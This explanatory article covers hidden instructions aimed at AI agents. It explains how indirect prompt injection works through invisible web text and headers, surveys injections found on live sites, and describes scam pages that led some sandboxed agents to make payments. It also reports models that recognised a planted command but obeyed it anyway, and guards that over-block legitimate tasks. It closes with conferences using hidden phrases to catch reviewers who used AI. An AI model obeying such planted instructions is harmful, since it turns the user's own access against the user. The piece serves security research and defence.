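# Hidden instructions that detect AI agents and hidden instructions that hijack them

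## One mechanism behind detecting agents and hijacking them

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools such as a browser, an email account or a file system. To book a flight or summarise a folder of documents, it reads web pages, messages and files. Some of these contain hidden instructions, which are text written for a language model and placed where a human reader will not normally see it. A website owner may want to know whether a machine is filling in a form meant for people, and can plant a detection prompt, a hidden instruction meant to make an AI system reveal itself, for example by including a set phrase. An attacker plants similar text to hijack the agent, which means making it pursue an outsider's goal instead of, or alongside, its user's task.

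Detecting an agent and hijacking it both depend on the agent obeying hidden instructions in what it reads. Companies that build agents want them to stop obeying strangers, but an agent that stops will also ignore the detection prompt. It is unclear whether one agent can resist embedded commands and still notice and act on a legitimate request. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) counted about 16 hidden instructions per million issues, pull requests and comments on the code-sharing site GitHub.

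### How an agent reads

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as conventional software combined with a language model. The model has a memory, an environment to work in, and tools. Retrieval tools bring text into the model, while execution tools change something outside it, for instance by sending an email or running a command.

A program runs these parts in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop for OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The program assembles a prompt from the developer's instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. This text becomes a sequence of tokens, which are integers that stand for entries in the model's vocabulary, and the model generates more tokens to follow them. If the new tokens form a request to use a tool, the program runs the tool, adds the output to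 the prompt and queries the model again. If they form an answer to the user, the loop ends.

Each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so a page that the agent opens early in a task stays in the prompt at every later step, at least until the program condenses the conversation to save room. A single request can involve hundreds of tool calls.

Each item in the initial Codex prompt is labelled with a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in decreasing order of priority), which Bolin says indicates "how much weight the associated content should have". OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* similarly describes a chain of command in which every instruction has an authority level, and the company instructs the model to respect these levels. The model has learned to follow the ranking, but in the basic loop no other component checks which part of the sequence prompted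 a tool call before the program runs it.

### The missing boundary

In September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples in which OpenAI's GPT-3 was given a sentence to translate and instead followed a command inside it. A day later, Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed calling this prompt injection, after SQL injection, an older attack in which a visitor types a database command into a field meant for a name. In both cases, a developer has combined trusted instructions and untrusted text in one string. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by sending the visitor's text to the database separately, so that it is never executed. Willison hoped for a similar fix for language models, but by April 2023 he had added a note that it looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on current architectures.

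Perez and Ribeiro (2022), in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, studied direct injection, in which an attacker who controls the user's input to a GPT-3 application replaces the application's goal or extracts its instructions. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, studied attackers who never touch the application and instead leave text where the model is likely to retrieve it. They called this indirect prompt injection. Here the user is the victim, and anyone who can publish a page or send an email can attempt the attack. Nearly all hidden instructions aimed at agents are indirect.

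Nobody has found an equivalent of the parameterised query for language models. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C attributes this to how the models work. A database engine handles instructions and data differently, so engineers can enforce the separation, whereas a language model only predicts the next token from the text so far, without distinguishing between the two. In security, a "confused deputy" is a program that an outsider can trick into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies, and expects that developers will have to limit the damage because they may never remove the cause.

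Developers already mark retrieved content with a tool role, meaning that the model should use the content but never obey it. A model might learn a reliable boundary even though nobody built one in, and Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, looked for one in models' internal states. They trained simple classifiers on identical passages wrapped in different role tags, so that the classifiers could learn only what the tags do to the model's activations. They then gave a small open model a conversation about gardening and measured how strongly the passages written in the style of a model's private reasoning registered as reasoning. The figure was 85% with correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% with the whole conversation tagged as the user's words. In this test, the passages registered as reasoning because of their style, and the tags made almost no difference.

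That example is one conversation with one model, but a larger experiment provides stronger evidence. Across more than 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, attack success rose from 2% where the classifiers measured the least confusion about roles to 70% where they measured the most. The classifiers measured this confusion before the model generated any output. The boundary that training produces between roles seems to be a matter of degree, and text can cross it by sounding like the user.

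Agents do not obey every instruction they encounter. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), early models would often follow a planted command without question, but later ones are harder to fool. Attackers have responded by writing text that resembles ordinary office correspondence. The company argues that detecting such text is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the context that would expose it.

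### Text that only the machine reads

A web page is a file of words and layout commands, and a browser shows its user only part of it. Words can be invisible because of their colour, size or position, and some parts of the file, such as comments and metadata, never appear on the screen. Murray (2025) explains in *PhantomLint* that software that converts a web page or PDF to text includes the invisible words, so a model that works from that text receives them too. Greshake and colleagues observed this in the Bing Chat sidebar of Microsoft's Edge browser, where instructions on the open page influenced the model although the user could not see them.

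Extracting a page's text also removes the cues that a passage is hidden, so a planted instruction looks like any other sentence. Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, took 100 distinct planted instructions from real pages and had 13 models summarise the pages in four formats. The models followed the planted instruction in 3.9% of runs on plain text and 1.1% of runs on HTML, the page's source code, where the markup still shows that a passage is hidden. Some of that gap is spurious, because a fifth of the HTML runs failed for other reasons, mostly because the page was too long for the model. But the models also followed the instruction in only 1.1% of runs on a structured snapshot of the rendered page, and just 3.5% of those runs failed. Losing the cues therefore probably does make models more likely to follow hidden instructions.

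### A form and a supplier's page

For example, an agent might have a browser, an email account and access to a folder of files. Its user might ask it to fill in a forum's sign-up form and to look up delivery times on a supplier's page.

The form contains an invisible line telling any AI that reads it to include a certain word. Khodayari and colleagues found this pattern on live sign-up pages, forums and support chats. When the model requests the page, the program fetches it, extracts the text, including the invisible line, and appends it to the sequence. The model then predicts what should come next, given the developer's instructions, the user's task, the form's visible questions and the hidden instruction. If the model follows the hidden instruction, the word appears in its answers. Once the program submits the form, the forum's owner knows that an agent filled it in, because no human visitor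 could have seen the request.

An attacker has left an invisible instruction on the supplier's page for the agent to forward a file from the folder to an outside address. The model requests this page too. The program extracts the text and appends it to the model's input, and the model predicts what comes next. If the model follows the instruction, its next output is a call to the email tool with the file attached. The program runs the model's tool calls, so it sends the file to the attacker.

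The two traces are the same until the agent obeys, but the consequences differ. Writing a word in a text box reveals something about the visitor, whereas forwarding the file uses the user's own access to harm the user. Security writers would add that the email falls outside the delegation, meaning what the user has authorised the agent to do. That is true, but the user did not ask for the word either. OpenAI defines prompt injection as an instruction in outside content meant to make the model do something its user did not request. By that definition, both the forum's owner and the attacker have committed it.

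| | Legitimate instruction: include the word | Malicious instruction: forward the file |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent obeys** | The forum's owner detects the agent | The attacker hijacks the agent |
| **Agent ignores** | The agent passes for a person | The attack fails and the errand continues |

An agent that responds to every instruction the same way gets both outcomes in one row of this table. If it obeys whatever it reads, the forum can detect it, but the attacker can also rob its user. If it ignores whatever it reads, its user is safe, but the forum can't detect it. Site owners and security engineers could both accept an agent that obeys the forum's instruction and ignores the attacker's (the top-left and bottom-right cells). To do that, the agent must tell the two instructions apart using text that anyone could have written.

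The column headings are also open to dispute. "Legitimate" is a judgment about the forum owner's reasons, and the user who sent the agent may not share it. Other third-party instructions (those in content that neither the user nor the developer wrote) can be harmless too, and the user often wants the agent to act on them. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that tests agents in simulated workplaces, includes a task in which the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. An agent that always refused to act on the contents of files could not pay it.

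### Noticing, reporting and obeying

The table treats ignoring a hidden instruction as one behaviour, which is too coarse. An agent can notice the instruction (recognise that a stranger is trying to direct it), report it to its user or to the site, and obey it. It can do any of these without the others.

Khodayari and colleagues checked every summary for an explicit mention of the planted instruction. Closed-source models flagged it in 25.1% of runs and small open models in 4.8%. These figures exclude any runs in which a model noticed the instruction but didn't mention it. In six runs, the model identified the instruction as malicious but still complied, in some cases producing the requested output along with a warning about the page.

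Detection prompts tend to need the opposite combination, a model that obeys the hidden instruction and doesn't report it. One preprint that Murray examined contained a hidden line asking AI reviewers to include a set phrase in the review and not to acknowledge the request. If a model had told the human reviewer about the line, the reviewer could have deleted the phrase and avoided detection.

Reporting a hidden instruction to the user is the only response that does no harm whether the instruction is meant to detect agents or hijack them. If the agent tells its user that the form has a hidden request for AI systems, the user can decide whether to answer it. If it mentions the line on the supplier's page, the user has a security warning. But the forum's owner learns nothing from a report that only the user sees.

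### How researchers keep score

Most of the evidence on hijacking consists of a few standard rates. Suppose a tester runs each of ten user tasks twice, once on clean content and once with an attacker's instruction planted in something the agent will read. The tester then repeats both runs with a filter that strips anything resembling a command from retrieved text. The numbers are invented.

| | No filter | With filter |
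|---|---|---|
| **Benign utility:** user tasks completed, no attack present | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| **Attack success rate:** cases in which the agent completes the attacker's goal | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| **Utility under attack:** user tasks completed, attack present | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

Debenedetti and colleagues count a task toward utility under attack only if the agent finishes it without adversarial side effects. If the unfiltered agent finished seven of its attacked tasks but forwarded a file during two of those seven, it scores five.

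The filter cut the attack success rate to a quarter, but it also made the agent fail three tasks out of eight when nobody was attacking, perhaps because it deleted the payment details from a bill. Blocking or ignoring legitimate content or actions in order to stop attacks is called over-defence. The attack success rate doesn't measure this loss, so an agent that refused all work would have a perfect rate of zero. Incompetence can also lower the rate. Among the models that Debenedetti and colleagues tested in 2024, the more capable ones tended to be easier to hijack, probably because the weaker ones failed at the attacker's tasks as well as the user's.

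These rates also reflect the security engineer's point of view. If the tester had planted the form's hidden instruction instead of the attacker's, they would have counted every detected agent as a successful attack.

Real guards can block legitimate work, as the imaginary filter did. *CT0* (2026), which presents a transformer model for cybersecurity, ran agents on 32 AgentDojo tasks with two attacks each. One guard cut successful attacks from 16 to 4 out of 64, but it also cut completed clean tasks from 23 to 13 out of 32. A fixed pattern-matching filter stopped every attack, but the agent behind it finished only 18 of the 64 attacked tasks, against 42 with no guard. Another guard let through only 2 attacks, and its agent still completed 22 of the 23 clean tasks completed without a guard. So a guard can stop most attacks without much over-defence, at least against two attacks whose wording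 never changed. An adaptive attack, which the attacker adjusts to the particular defence, is a harder test.

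## What hidden instructions on the open web ask for

Khodayari and colleagues collected instructions that people had already put on live websites and sorted them by purpose. In a benchmark, by contrast, researchers write the attacks themselves. Very few of the collected instructions were attempts to steal data. About a fifth were detection prompts, and many of the rest came from site owners who did not want machines to copy their pages.

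### A search of 1.2 billion addresses

The researchers processed about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. That half contained 1.2 billion URLs on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). They searched for set phrases because running a machine-learning detector over that much text would have cost too much. They gathered known injection phrases from earlier research and security reports, then swapped in other verbs, targets and identities to produce 3,963 variants.

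The search produced 27,860 matches in Common Crawl. More than half were false alarms, such as tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. Two reviewers judged whether each match gave a model an instruction or merely discussed one, labelling similar matches as a group and checking the rest individually. They made an exception for HTTP headers, the technical information a server sends before a page, and accepted every match there because such phrases have no ordinary use in headers. The rule is sensible, but matches accepted under it make up about half of the final total.

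In Common Crawl, the reviewers confirmed 12,075 instances on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts. That is about eight pages per million and one host in 87,000.

The researchers also queried Censys and Shodan, search engines that scan internet addresses directly and so find servers that no page links to. This raised the total to 15,387 instances on 2,042 hosts. Censys and Shodan supplied 1,757 of those hosts, but the researchers searched them specifically for injection phrases, so only the Common Crawl figures indicate how common hidden instructions are. One template, which tells the model to repeat a fixed string indefinitely, appears on 1,018 hosts. An unusual header called X-LLM appears on 1,017, so a single operator or program may be responsible for about half of the hosts in the dataset.

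### Purposes

Khodayari and colleagues grouped the instructions by meaning and labelled each group by hand. Some instructions have several labels, so the rows below add up to more than 15,387.

| Purpose | Instances | Hosts | Typical request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system | 8,894 | 1,864 | Output random numbers or endless repetition |
| Protect data | 4,093 | 1,795 | Do not train on or reuse this text |
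| Identify AI bots | 3,096 | 245 | Include a set word in the response |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 | Drop the current task and do something else |
| Manipulate reputation | 1,521 | 139 | Recommend a product or cite this page |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 | Reveal the developer's instructions or secret keys |

The researchers class disruption as offensive and data protection as defensive, but the two overlap heavily. The host counts in those rows add up to 3,659, so at least 1,617 of the 2,042 hosts must appear in both. One site owner told models to return random numbers, and added that anyone who trains a model on the site gives up their own intellectual property. Such an owner spoils a scraper's output to protect the content, so much of disruption, the largest category, is probably less hostile than its name suggests. The category also includes 157 more harmful commands, such as deleting files or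 database tables.

Of the 3,096 detection prompts, 2,499 follow a challenge-response pattern, in which an AI reader must include something in its answer that a person would not. One job advert told AI tools to open any application with a phrase admitting that a bot wrote it, and told human applicants to ignore the line. The other 598 or so prompts are honeypots, which ask the agent to take a revealing action, such as contacting an outside address. These honeypots come from only 41 pages on 18 hosts.

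A few prolific sites also inflate the counts in other rows. Over a third of the reputation cases come from one host, whose owner told models to treat each page as the authoritative source on its subject. Only 48 come from job candidates trying to improve their own ratings.

Of the 13 attempted thefts, nine target the developer's instructions and four target secrets. One of the 13 also includes a request for a limerick about cheese.

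### The same wording for almost every purpose

In 15,309 of the 15,387 instances, the hidden text tells the model to drop its existing task and do something else, which Khodayari and colleagues call task override. Task override appears in 98% of detection prompts and over 99% of those for disruption, data protection and reputation. About 43% of all instances also use jailbreak language, which tells the model that its usual restrictions no longer apply. More than a third of detection prompts do this, although a forum owner who only wants the model to enter one word in a text box probably doesn't need to.

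The researchers suggest that defenders look for override wording first. That would catch most of the attacks in this dataset and would also remove the detection prompts.

However, the search method probably exaggerates how uniform the wording is. Many of the search phrases tell models to ignore their instructions, so the search would find owners who used that wording but could easily miss one who politely asked AI visitors to identify themselves. It would also miss instructions in images, in other languages or in disguised spelling. Khodayari and colleagues therefore treat their count as a lower bound.

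The same sentences also recur from page to page. The instances reduce to 363 templates, 54 of which cover 95% of cases. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, researchers at the security company Forcepoint also found templates shared across domains, and took them as a sign of "organized tooling". Khodayari and colleagues, however, found no evidence of coordination. Four of their ten most common templates occur on only one host each, which means much of the repetition comes from one owner printing the same line on every page. A famous phrase can also spread between sites because people copy it.

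### Where the instructions are and who writes them

About half of the instructions (7,887) are in HTTP headers, mostly in custom fields such as X-AI. Browsers never display these headers. Another 1,996 are in structured data, a machine-readable description of the page for search engines, and about 900 are in comments and metadata.

The remaining 4,608 instructions are in the ordinary elements that make up a page. When the researchers reloaded those pages in January 2026, they classed 2,703 of the instructions as hidden and only 236 as visible. Most of the rest were no longer on the pages. The most common ways of hiding text were to give it nearly the same colour as the background, cover it with another element, or place it outside the visible area. The researchers counted text as hidden if its contrast with the background was below 4.5 to 1, the accessibility minimum for ordinary text. Many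 people can read text just below that limit, so the number of visible instructions is probably higher than 236.

Site operators wrote 81% of the instances in Common Crawl. Another 18% were in material that others had supplied to a platform, such as job adverts and marketplace listings, and under 2% were in comments and similar posts. Attackers like the one in the earlier example, who plants an instruction on a supplier's page, are therefore rare in this dataset. An instruction written by a site's operator can still be harmful, since a scammer can own a website.

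Many of the instructions have been online for a long time. The researchers checked older copies of the affected Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive. Where a copy existed, 93% of pages already had an instruction three months earlier, 77% six months earlier and 66% a year earlier. These figures cover only pages that still had an instruction in October 2025, so they leave out any that owners had removed by then. By the January check, about a third of the instructions in ordinary page elements had disappeared, in some cases because an owner had closed a job listing or changed a form.

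### How often models obeyed

Khodayari and colleagues drew the 100 instructions for their summarisation experiment at random from this dataset. They tested each one with 13 models and four page formats, for a total of 5,200 runs, and read every output. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 runs, or 1.6%.

| Model class | Models | Followed the instruction | Mentioned the injection | Failed to produce a usable summary |
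|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open | 3 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 16.2% |
| Medium open | 5 | 0.6% | 20.7% | 14.2% |
| Large open | 3 | 1.2% | 13.8% | 12.0% |
| Closed-source | 2 | 0.6% | 25.1% | 3.9% |

The three small models produced 50 of the 81 obedient runs. On plain text, the riskiest format, they obeyed 8% of the time, compared with 2.4% to 3.4% for the other classes. The large open models obeyed more often than the medium ones and recognised fewer injections, so size does not fully explain the differences. The closed-source class contains only GPT-5.4 and Seed-2.0-mini, so its figures are weak evidence about commercial models in general.

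The rate was lowest, at 0.2%, when the models received the server's raw response, including its headers. A quarter of those runs failed because the input was too long for the model, but excluding them raises the rate only to about 0.3%, so the models do seem to disregard instructions in raw responses.

Across all the runs, models mentioned the injection in 838 and complied anyway in six of those, once by switching to German. They complied in 75 of the other 4,362 runs, a rate more than twice as high. Part of the difference arises because the small models recognised the fewest injections and obeyed the most.

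The overall compliance rate of 1.6% is hard to apply to real agents. An instruction in a header reaches the model only in the raw format, so the models couldn't have obeyed any header instructions in the sample in the other three formats. The researchers also sampled from distinct wordings, which gives a line found on one page the same weight as a line found on thousands. They report compliance by format and model, but not separately for detection prompts.

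The task also matters. A stray word has little place in a summary, whereas an agent filling in a form is already writing text for the site's owner. The agent might be more likely to follow a detection prompt, or less likely if its developer has added safeguards that a bare model lacks. Khodayari and colleagues expect that other tasks could raise or lower the rates, and they did not test whether an instruction that changes a summary would also change an agent's later actions.

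### Reports of malicious campaigns

A site owner can also show an instruction only to visitors that look like AI agents and serve everyone else a clean page. Common Crawl would miss such instructions, and it misses most social media and everything in private inboxes. Security companies can see some of what it misses through telemetry, the data their products collect while scanning pages and messages for customers. Telemetry is good evidence that someone has attempted an attack and of how they built it, but poor evidence of how common the attack is, because companies seldom publish how many pages they scanned. It also usually can't establish whether the attack worked, because the scanner records the page and not what an agent did after reading it.

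Google avoided part of this problem in *AI threats in the wild* (2026) by searching Common Crawl, as Khodayari and colleagues did. Its researchers searched for known phrases, used Gemini to judge whether the matching text belonged on the page, and then reviewed the results by hand. Instances in the malicious category rose by 32% between the archive's November 2025 and February 2026 editions. Google gives no counts, so the rise could be from 25 to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Editions also vary between two and three billion pages, so part of the increase may come from a difference in size if Google did not adjust for it.

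Google's researchers considered the attacks unsophisticated. They found a small number of attempts to steal data and several sites with commands to delete a visitor's files, and attributed most of these to individuals running experiments or pranks. They saw no significant use of the more advanced techniques that security researchers published in 2025, but they expect attacks to grow in scale and sophistication. They also found harmless instructions, including some meant to add useful context to AI summaries of the page.

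*Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report by Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, Unit 42, gives a more alarming account. It describes 13 cases from the company's telemetry. The most elaborate is a scam advertisement for "military glasses", whose page contained 24 hidden attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it. Another page contained instructions for agents to send $5,000 to a PayPal account. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which an attack like the one in the glasses advertisement had worked on a deployed ad-checking system.

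Unit 42 rates an instruction's severity by what would happen if it worked, regardless of how likely that is, so a one-line comment telling an AI to delete its database ranks as critical. Attempts to destroy data make up 14.2% of Unit 42's detections, whereas commands to run destructive code or similar make up about 1% of the instances that Khodayari and colleagues found. The two teams searched different material and defined their categories differently. Unit 42 also published no totals, so nobody outside the company can tell how many pages its 14.2% represents. Its figures also include jokes, such as a blogger's hidden request for the word "cabbage" five million times.

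The Unit 42 article opens with an instruction for AI agents to treat the page as educational and not to follow the commands it describes. An agent that ignored all third-party instructions would ignore this one too, but it would not follow the commands anyway.

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, from July 2026, tests whether models fall for live scams. In one campaign, attackers built a fake documentation page for a Python library and pushed it up the search rankings. They used off-screen text and structured data to tell AI agents that they needed a $3 licence key to fix an error. Zscaler built an agent that could browse and make payments, and ran it with 26 models in a sandbox with no real money. Four of the models, two Llama and two Gemini, made the payment.

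That is 15%, about ten times the obedience rate in the summarisation experiment. The scam page may have worked better because it presents the payment as a step in the user's own task, whereas most of the instructions in the survey tell the model to abandon its task. But the Zscaler result comes from one page and an agent with no spending limit, which few sensible users would deploy.

In the second campaign, a fake site impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and hidden text told models to treat it as the official site. No model accepted the fake when Zscaler supplied the real site for comparison. Without that comparison, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it appeared among other web sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it appeared alone.

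Zscaler calls these results "measurable real-world impact", but they come from its own tests. The cryptocurrency wallet in the payment scam had received money, but in larger amounts than the page requested, and Zscaler suggests that the attacker had used the wallet before. Neither the tests nor the wallet's deposits show that any user's agent paid. Yet *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident database, states that the campaigns caused financial losses.

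The vendors' reports also overlap. Unit 42 and Zscaler both list the same running-shoe site, so adding up their cases counts it twice. Zscaler traced that site and nine others to a single GitHub account, which is much better evidence of an organised operation than a shared template is.

Email attacks can work without any tool call. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a campaign, analysed by the security company Barracuda, whose messages carried a password-protected attachment for the human recipient and hidden text for the recipient's AI assistant. If the assistant obeyed, its summary of the inbox could present the message as legitimate or urgent, and the person might open the attachment. In another example, hidden text in an invoice told the assistant to add a fake priority task to change a supplier's payment details. Barracuda did not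 say how widespread the campaign was.

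## Hidden prompts used to catch AI-written peer reviews

Khodayari and colleagues could count the detection prompts on public websites but not the agents they caught, because only a site's owner sees what visitors send back. Conference organisers can see the responses to their prompts, since they both send out the papers and receive the reviews. In 2026 two large machine-learning conferences, ICML and NeurIPS, hid detection prompts in the papers under review to catch reviewers who had given the papers to a language model.

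In peer review, researchers judge one another's papers before publication. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that submissions to ICML rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026. Some reviewers upload the paper to a chatbot and submit whatever it writes. Many venues forbid this but struggle to enforce the rule. Programs that detect AI-written text often flag reviews that a person wrote and a model only polished. At a conference with tens of thousands of reviews, even a low error rate could mean hundreds of false accusations.

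### Drawing, hiding and searching for a phrase

In *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*, Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025) developed a way to detect these reviews without relying on writing style. The organisers compile a long list of phrases and draw one at random for each paper. They hide an instruction in the paper's PDF for any language model reviewing it to include that phrase. They then search each review for its paper's phrase.

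The researchers tried three kinds of phrase. The first was a fabricated citation that combined a common American surname with a year between 2014 and 2024, which gave 109,989 possibilities. The second was a stock opening of about five words, with a few interchangeable options at each position, which gave 1,200 combinations. The third was a technical term from the 1,000 rarest keywords in papers submitted to ICLR 2024, another machine-learning conference.

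They also compared ways of hiding the instruction. The simplest was white text on the last page's white background. Others were small text in French and a font that displays different letters from the ones stored in the file. The most elaborate was a string of apparent nonsense that an optimisation program had tuned to make a particular model produce the phrase.

### Why a random draw protects honest reviewers

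Suppose a reviewer writes a review without AI, and it happens to contain 5 of the 1,000 technical terms. The organisers drew the paper's term at random, without regard to the reviewer, so the chance that they drew one of those five is 5 in 1,000. In general, a human-written review that contains v phrases from a list of N has a v/N chance of a false match, whatever the reviewer's style. If the organisers don't flag reviews that contain more than k phrases from the list, the false positive rate is at most k/N for every reviewer.

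A detector that looks for typical AI wording offers no such protection. Its error rate is an average over past reviewers, so it could repeatedly and wrongly flag someone who naturally writes like a model. People's writing also changes, partly because they pick up habits from the models they use.

The argument holds only if the reviewer has not seen the phrase. If a reviewer finds the hidden instruction and quotes it in a complaint, the review will contain the phrase for an innocent reason, so the organisers need a person to read matching reviews and identify such cases.

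Even a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce about ten false accusations among 10,000 honest reviews. Rao and colleagues therefore control the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of falsely flagging at least one review in the whole set.

The standard tool for this is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable error by the number of tests. To keep the family-wise error rate at 5% across 10,000 reviews, each review could have a false positive rate of at most 5 in a million. But with 1,200 possible openings, a human-written review that begins with one of them has a 1 in 1,200 chance of a false match. No match could meet the threshold, so the test would have no statistical power, and the organisers could not flag even a reviewer who had pasted in a model's output word for word. Even the list of citations is too short, since its lowest possible false positive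 rate is about 9 in a million. The less strict Holm-Bonferroni method fails too, because its first comparison uses the same threshold.

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error equally among the reviews, but most of it goes unused because a review that contains nothing from the list cannot match by chance. Of 10,022 reviews from ICLR 2021, written before ChatGPT existed, only 2.6% contained any of the possible citations.

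Rao and colleagues instead count every appearance of a listed phrase across all the reviews. If the list has N phrases and they appear S times in total, the expected number of false matches is at most S/N, and so is the family-wise error rate. For the ICLR 2021 reviews, S is about 320 and N is 109,989, which gives a bound of about 0.003. The organisers could therefore flag every match and still keep the family-wise error rate under 1%. When S is too high, the organisers discard the reviews and phrases that contribute most to it until it is low enough. They do all this before looking at which phrases they drew, so the draw remains random relative to the reviews and phrases they keep.

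### Obedience, paraphrasing and detection

Rao and colleagues tested the method on GPT-4o, o1-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, mostly with 100 papers submitted to ICLR 2024. The table gives the range across models for prompts hidden as white text. For the last column, they mixed 100 AI-written reviews that contained the drawn phrase into the ICLR 2021 reviews and capped the family-wise error rate at 1%.

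| Kind of phrase | Possible phrases | Model included it | Survived paraphrasing by another model | AI-written reviews caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated citation | 109,989 | 95–100% | 94–100% | 100 of 100 |
| Stock opening | 1,200 | 80–96% | 0% | 6 of 100 |
| Rare technical term | 1,000 | 45–95% | 81–95% | 0 of 100 |

The test flagged none of the 10,022 original reviews, and none of another 28,028 from ICLR 2024. The length of the list of possible terms or citations mattered as much as whether the models followed the hidden instruction. Models usually included the technical term, and it usually survived paraphrasing, but the list of 1,000 terms was too short for the organisers to flag anyone at that error rate. When they used citations instead, they still caught 92 of the 100 reviews after lowering the cap on the error rate to 0.1%.

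A suspicious reviewer could ask the model whether the paper contains hidden instructions. When asked, GPT-4o found the instruction to include a citation in 19% of papers, the instruction to use a technical term in 9%, and the instruction to open the review a certain way in 3%. In some cases it identified the instruction but still followed it when asked for a review, much as a few models did in the web experiment.

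Cutting off the last page evades detection more effectively. The researchers tried to counter this by moving the instruction to an earlier page, but GPT-4o then followed it much less often. Compliance fell from 87% to 46% for an instruction to include a citation, hidden with the altered font, and from 80% to 21% for an instruction to use a specific opening, hidden in white text.

The other ways of hiding the instruction worked less consistently. French text worked for citations (92–97%) but rarely for the other phrases. The altered font worked almost every time on OpenAI's models and almost never on Gemini, perhaps because Gemini reads the page as an image. The nonsense strings worked on at least 17 of 20 documents in each test, but only with two older open models whose internals the researchers could use to tune the text. The method also worked on grant proposals, where GPT-4o included the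 phrase in 77% to 89% of its reviews.

### ICML 2026

ICML 2026 had two policies on reviewers' use of language models. The conservative policy banned them at every stage. The permissive policy let reviewers use them to understand the paper and related work and to polish their own writing, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. Authors required the conservative policy for 29% of main-track papers. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains that every reviewer assigned to the conservative policy had either chosen it or accepted both. The reviewers ICML punished had therefore agreed to the ban.

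The organisers compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases, drew two for each paper and hid an instruction in the paper to include both in the review. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, the instruction worked more than 80% of the time for most models. Khodayari and colleagues measured a far lower rate, 1.6%, for instructions from the web. The difference is probably in part because including a phrase fits the task of writing a review, but the models and file formats also differed.

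The conference flagged a review only if it contained both phrases. A person then checked each flagged review, for instance to exclude those that only commented on the hidden text. Under the conservative policy, the conference flagged and deleted 795 reviews by 506 reviewers. Fifty-one of those reviewers had used a model in more than half of their reviews, so the conference removed them from the reviewer pool and deleted the rest of their reviews too.

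Of the 506 reviewers, 398 were reciprocal reviewers, authors who had to review other papers because they had submitted their own. Regardless of merit, the conference rejected the 497 papers linked to them, about 2% of all submissions. The rejections also affected any co-authors of those papers.

In an update to their post, Agarwal and colleagues put the family-wise error rate, the chance of wrongly flagging at least one review, at 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. A rough calculation shows why the rate can be so low. A dictionary of 170,000 phrases contains about 14.4 billion possible pairs. If a human-written review happens to contain eight of the phrases (an illustrative number, since the conference did not publish the real one), those eight form 28 pairs. The chance that the paper's own pair is among them is 28 in 14.4 billion, or about one in 500 million for that review.

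According to the post, about 1% of all reviews were flagged, which implies a total of roughly 80,000. But the stated error rate covers only reviews under the conservative policy, which Kim and colleagues put at about 53,000. Multiplying 53,000 by the chance of error for each review gives about 1 in 10,000, which matches the stated rate. Using 80,000 would give about 1 in 6,500.

The risk depends on how many phrases each review is assumed to contain, but not enough to change the conclusion. It would be 1 in 27,000 with five phrases per review and about 1 in 1,400 with twenty. Drawing two phrases instead of one makes a much bigger difference. If the organisers had drawn only one, they would expect two or three false matches among the 53,000 reviews, assuming eight phrases per review.

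Chance therefore cannot plausibly explain even one of the 795 cases. Agarwal and colleagues say only that these reviewers used a model at some point, which does not mean that the model wrote the whole review. They make no judgment about the reviews' quality or the reviewers' intentions.

### Reviewers the test missed

The 795 reviews are a minimum. The method was public for almost the whole review period, and Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that it is easy to circumvent. A reviewer can remove the hidden text or rewrite the model's output, and some models ignore the instruction. The review then lacks the phrases and looks like honest work. *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026), which applies the idea to coursework, likewise does not treat a missing phrase as proof that a student worked alone.

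An anonymous survey after the conference suggests that the test missed most violations. Of 732 respondents who had reviewed under the conservative policy, 165 (22.5%) told Kim and colleagues that they had used a language model. The survey excluded reviewers the conference had caught, so the test had missed all 165. The test caught 506 reviewers, about 4.5% of those under the policy. The survey respondents were volunteers, and 41% of those who answered a question about ICML's top reviewing award had received it, compared with a quarter of all ICML reviewers. Adjusting for this difference raised the share who had used a language model only slightly, to 23.3%.

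Kim and colleagues also ran a sample of reviews through Pangram, a program that classifies text as human- or AI-written. Pangram classified only 52% of the reviews under the conservative policy as human-written, while the hidden prompts flagged 1.5% of the reviews under that policy. Such programs make mistakes, particularly with polished text, but Pangram would have to be wrong very often for the true rate of AI use to be as low as 1.5%.

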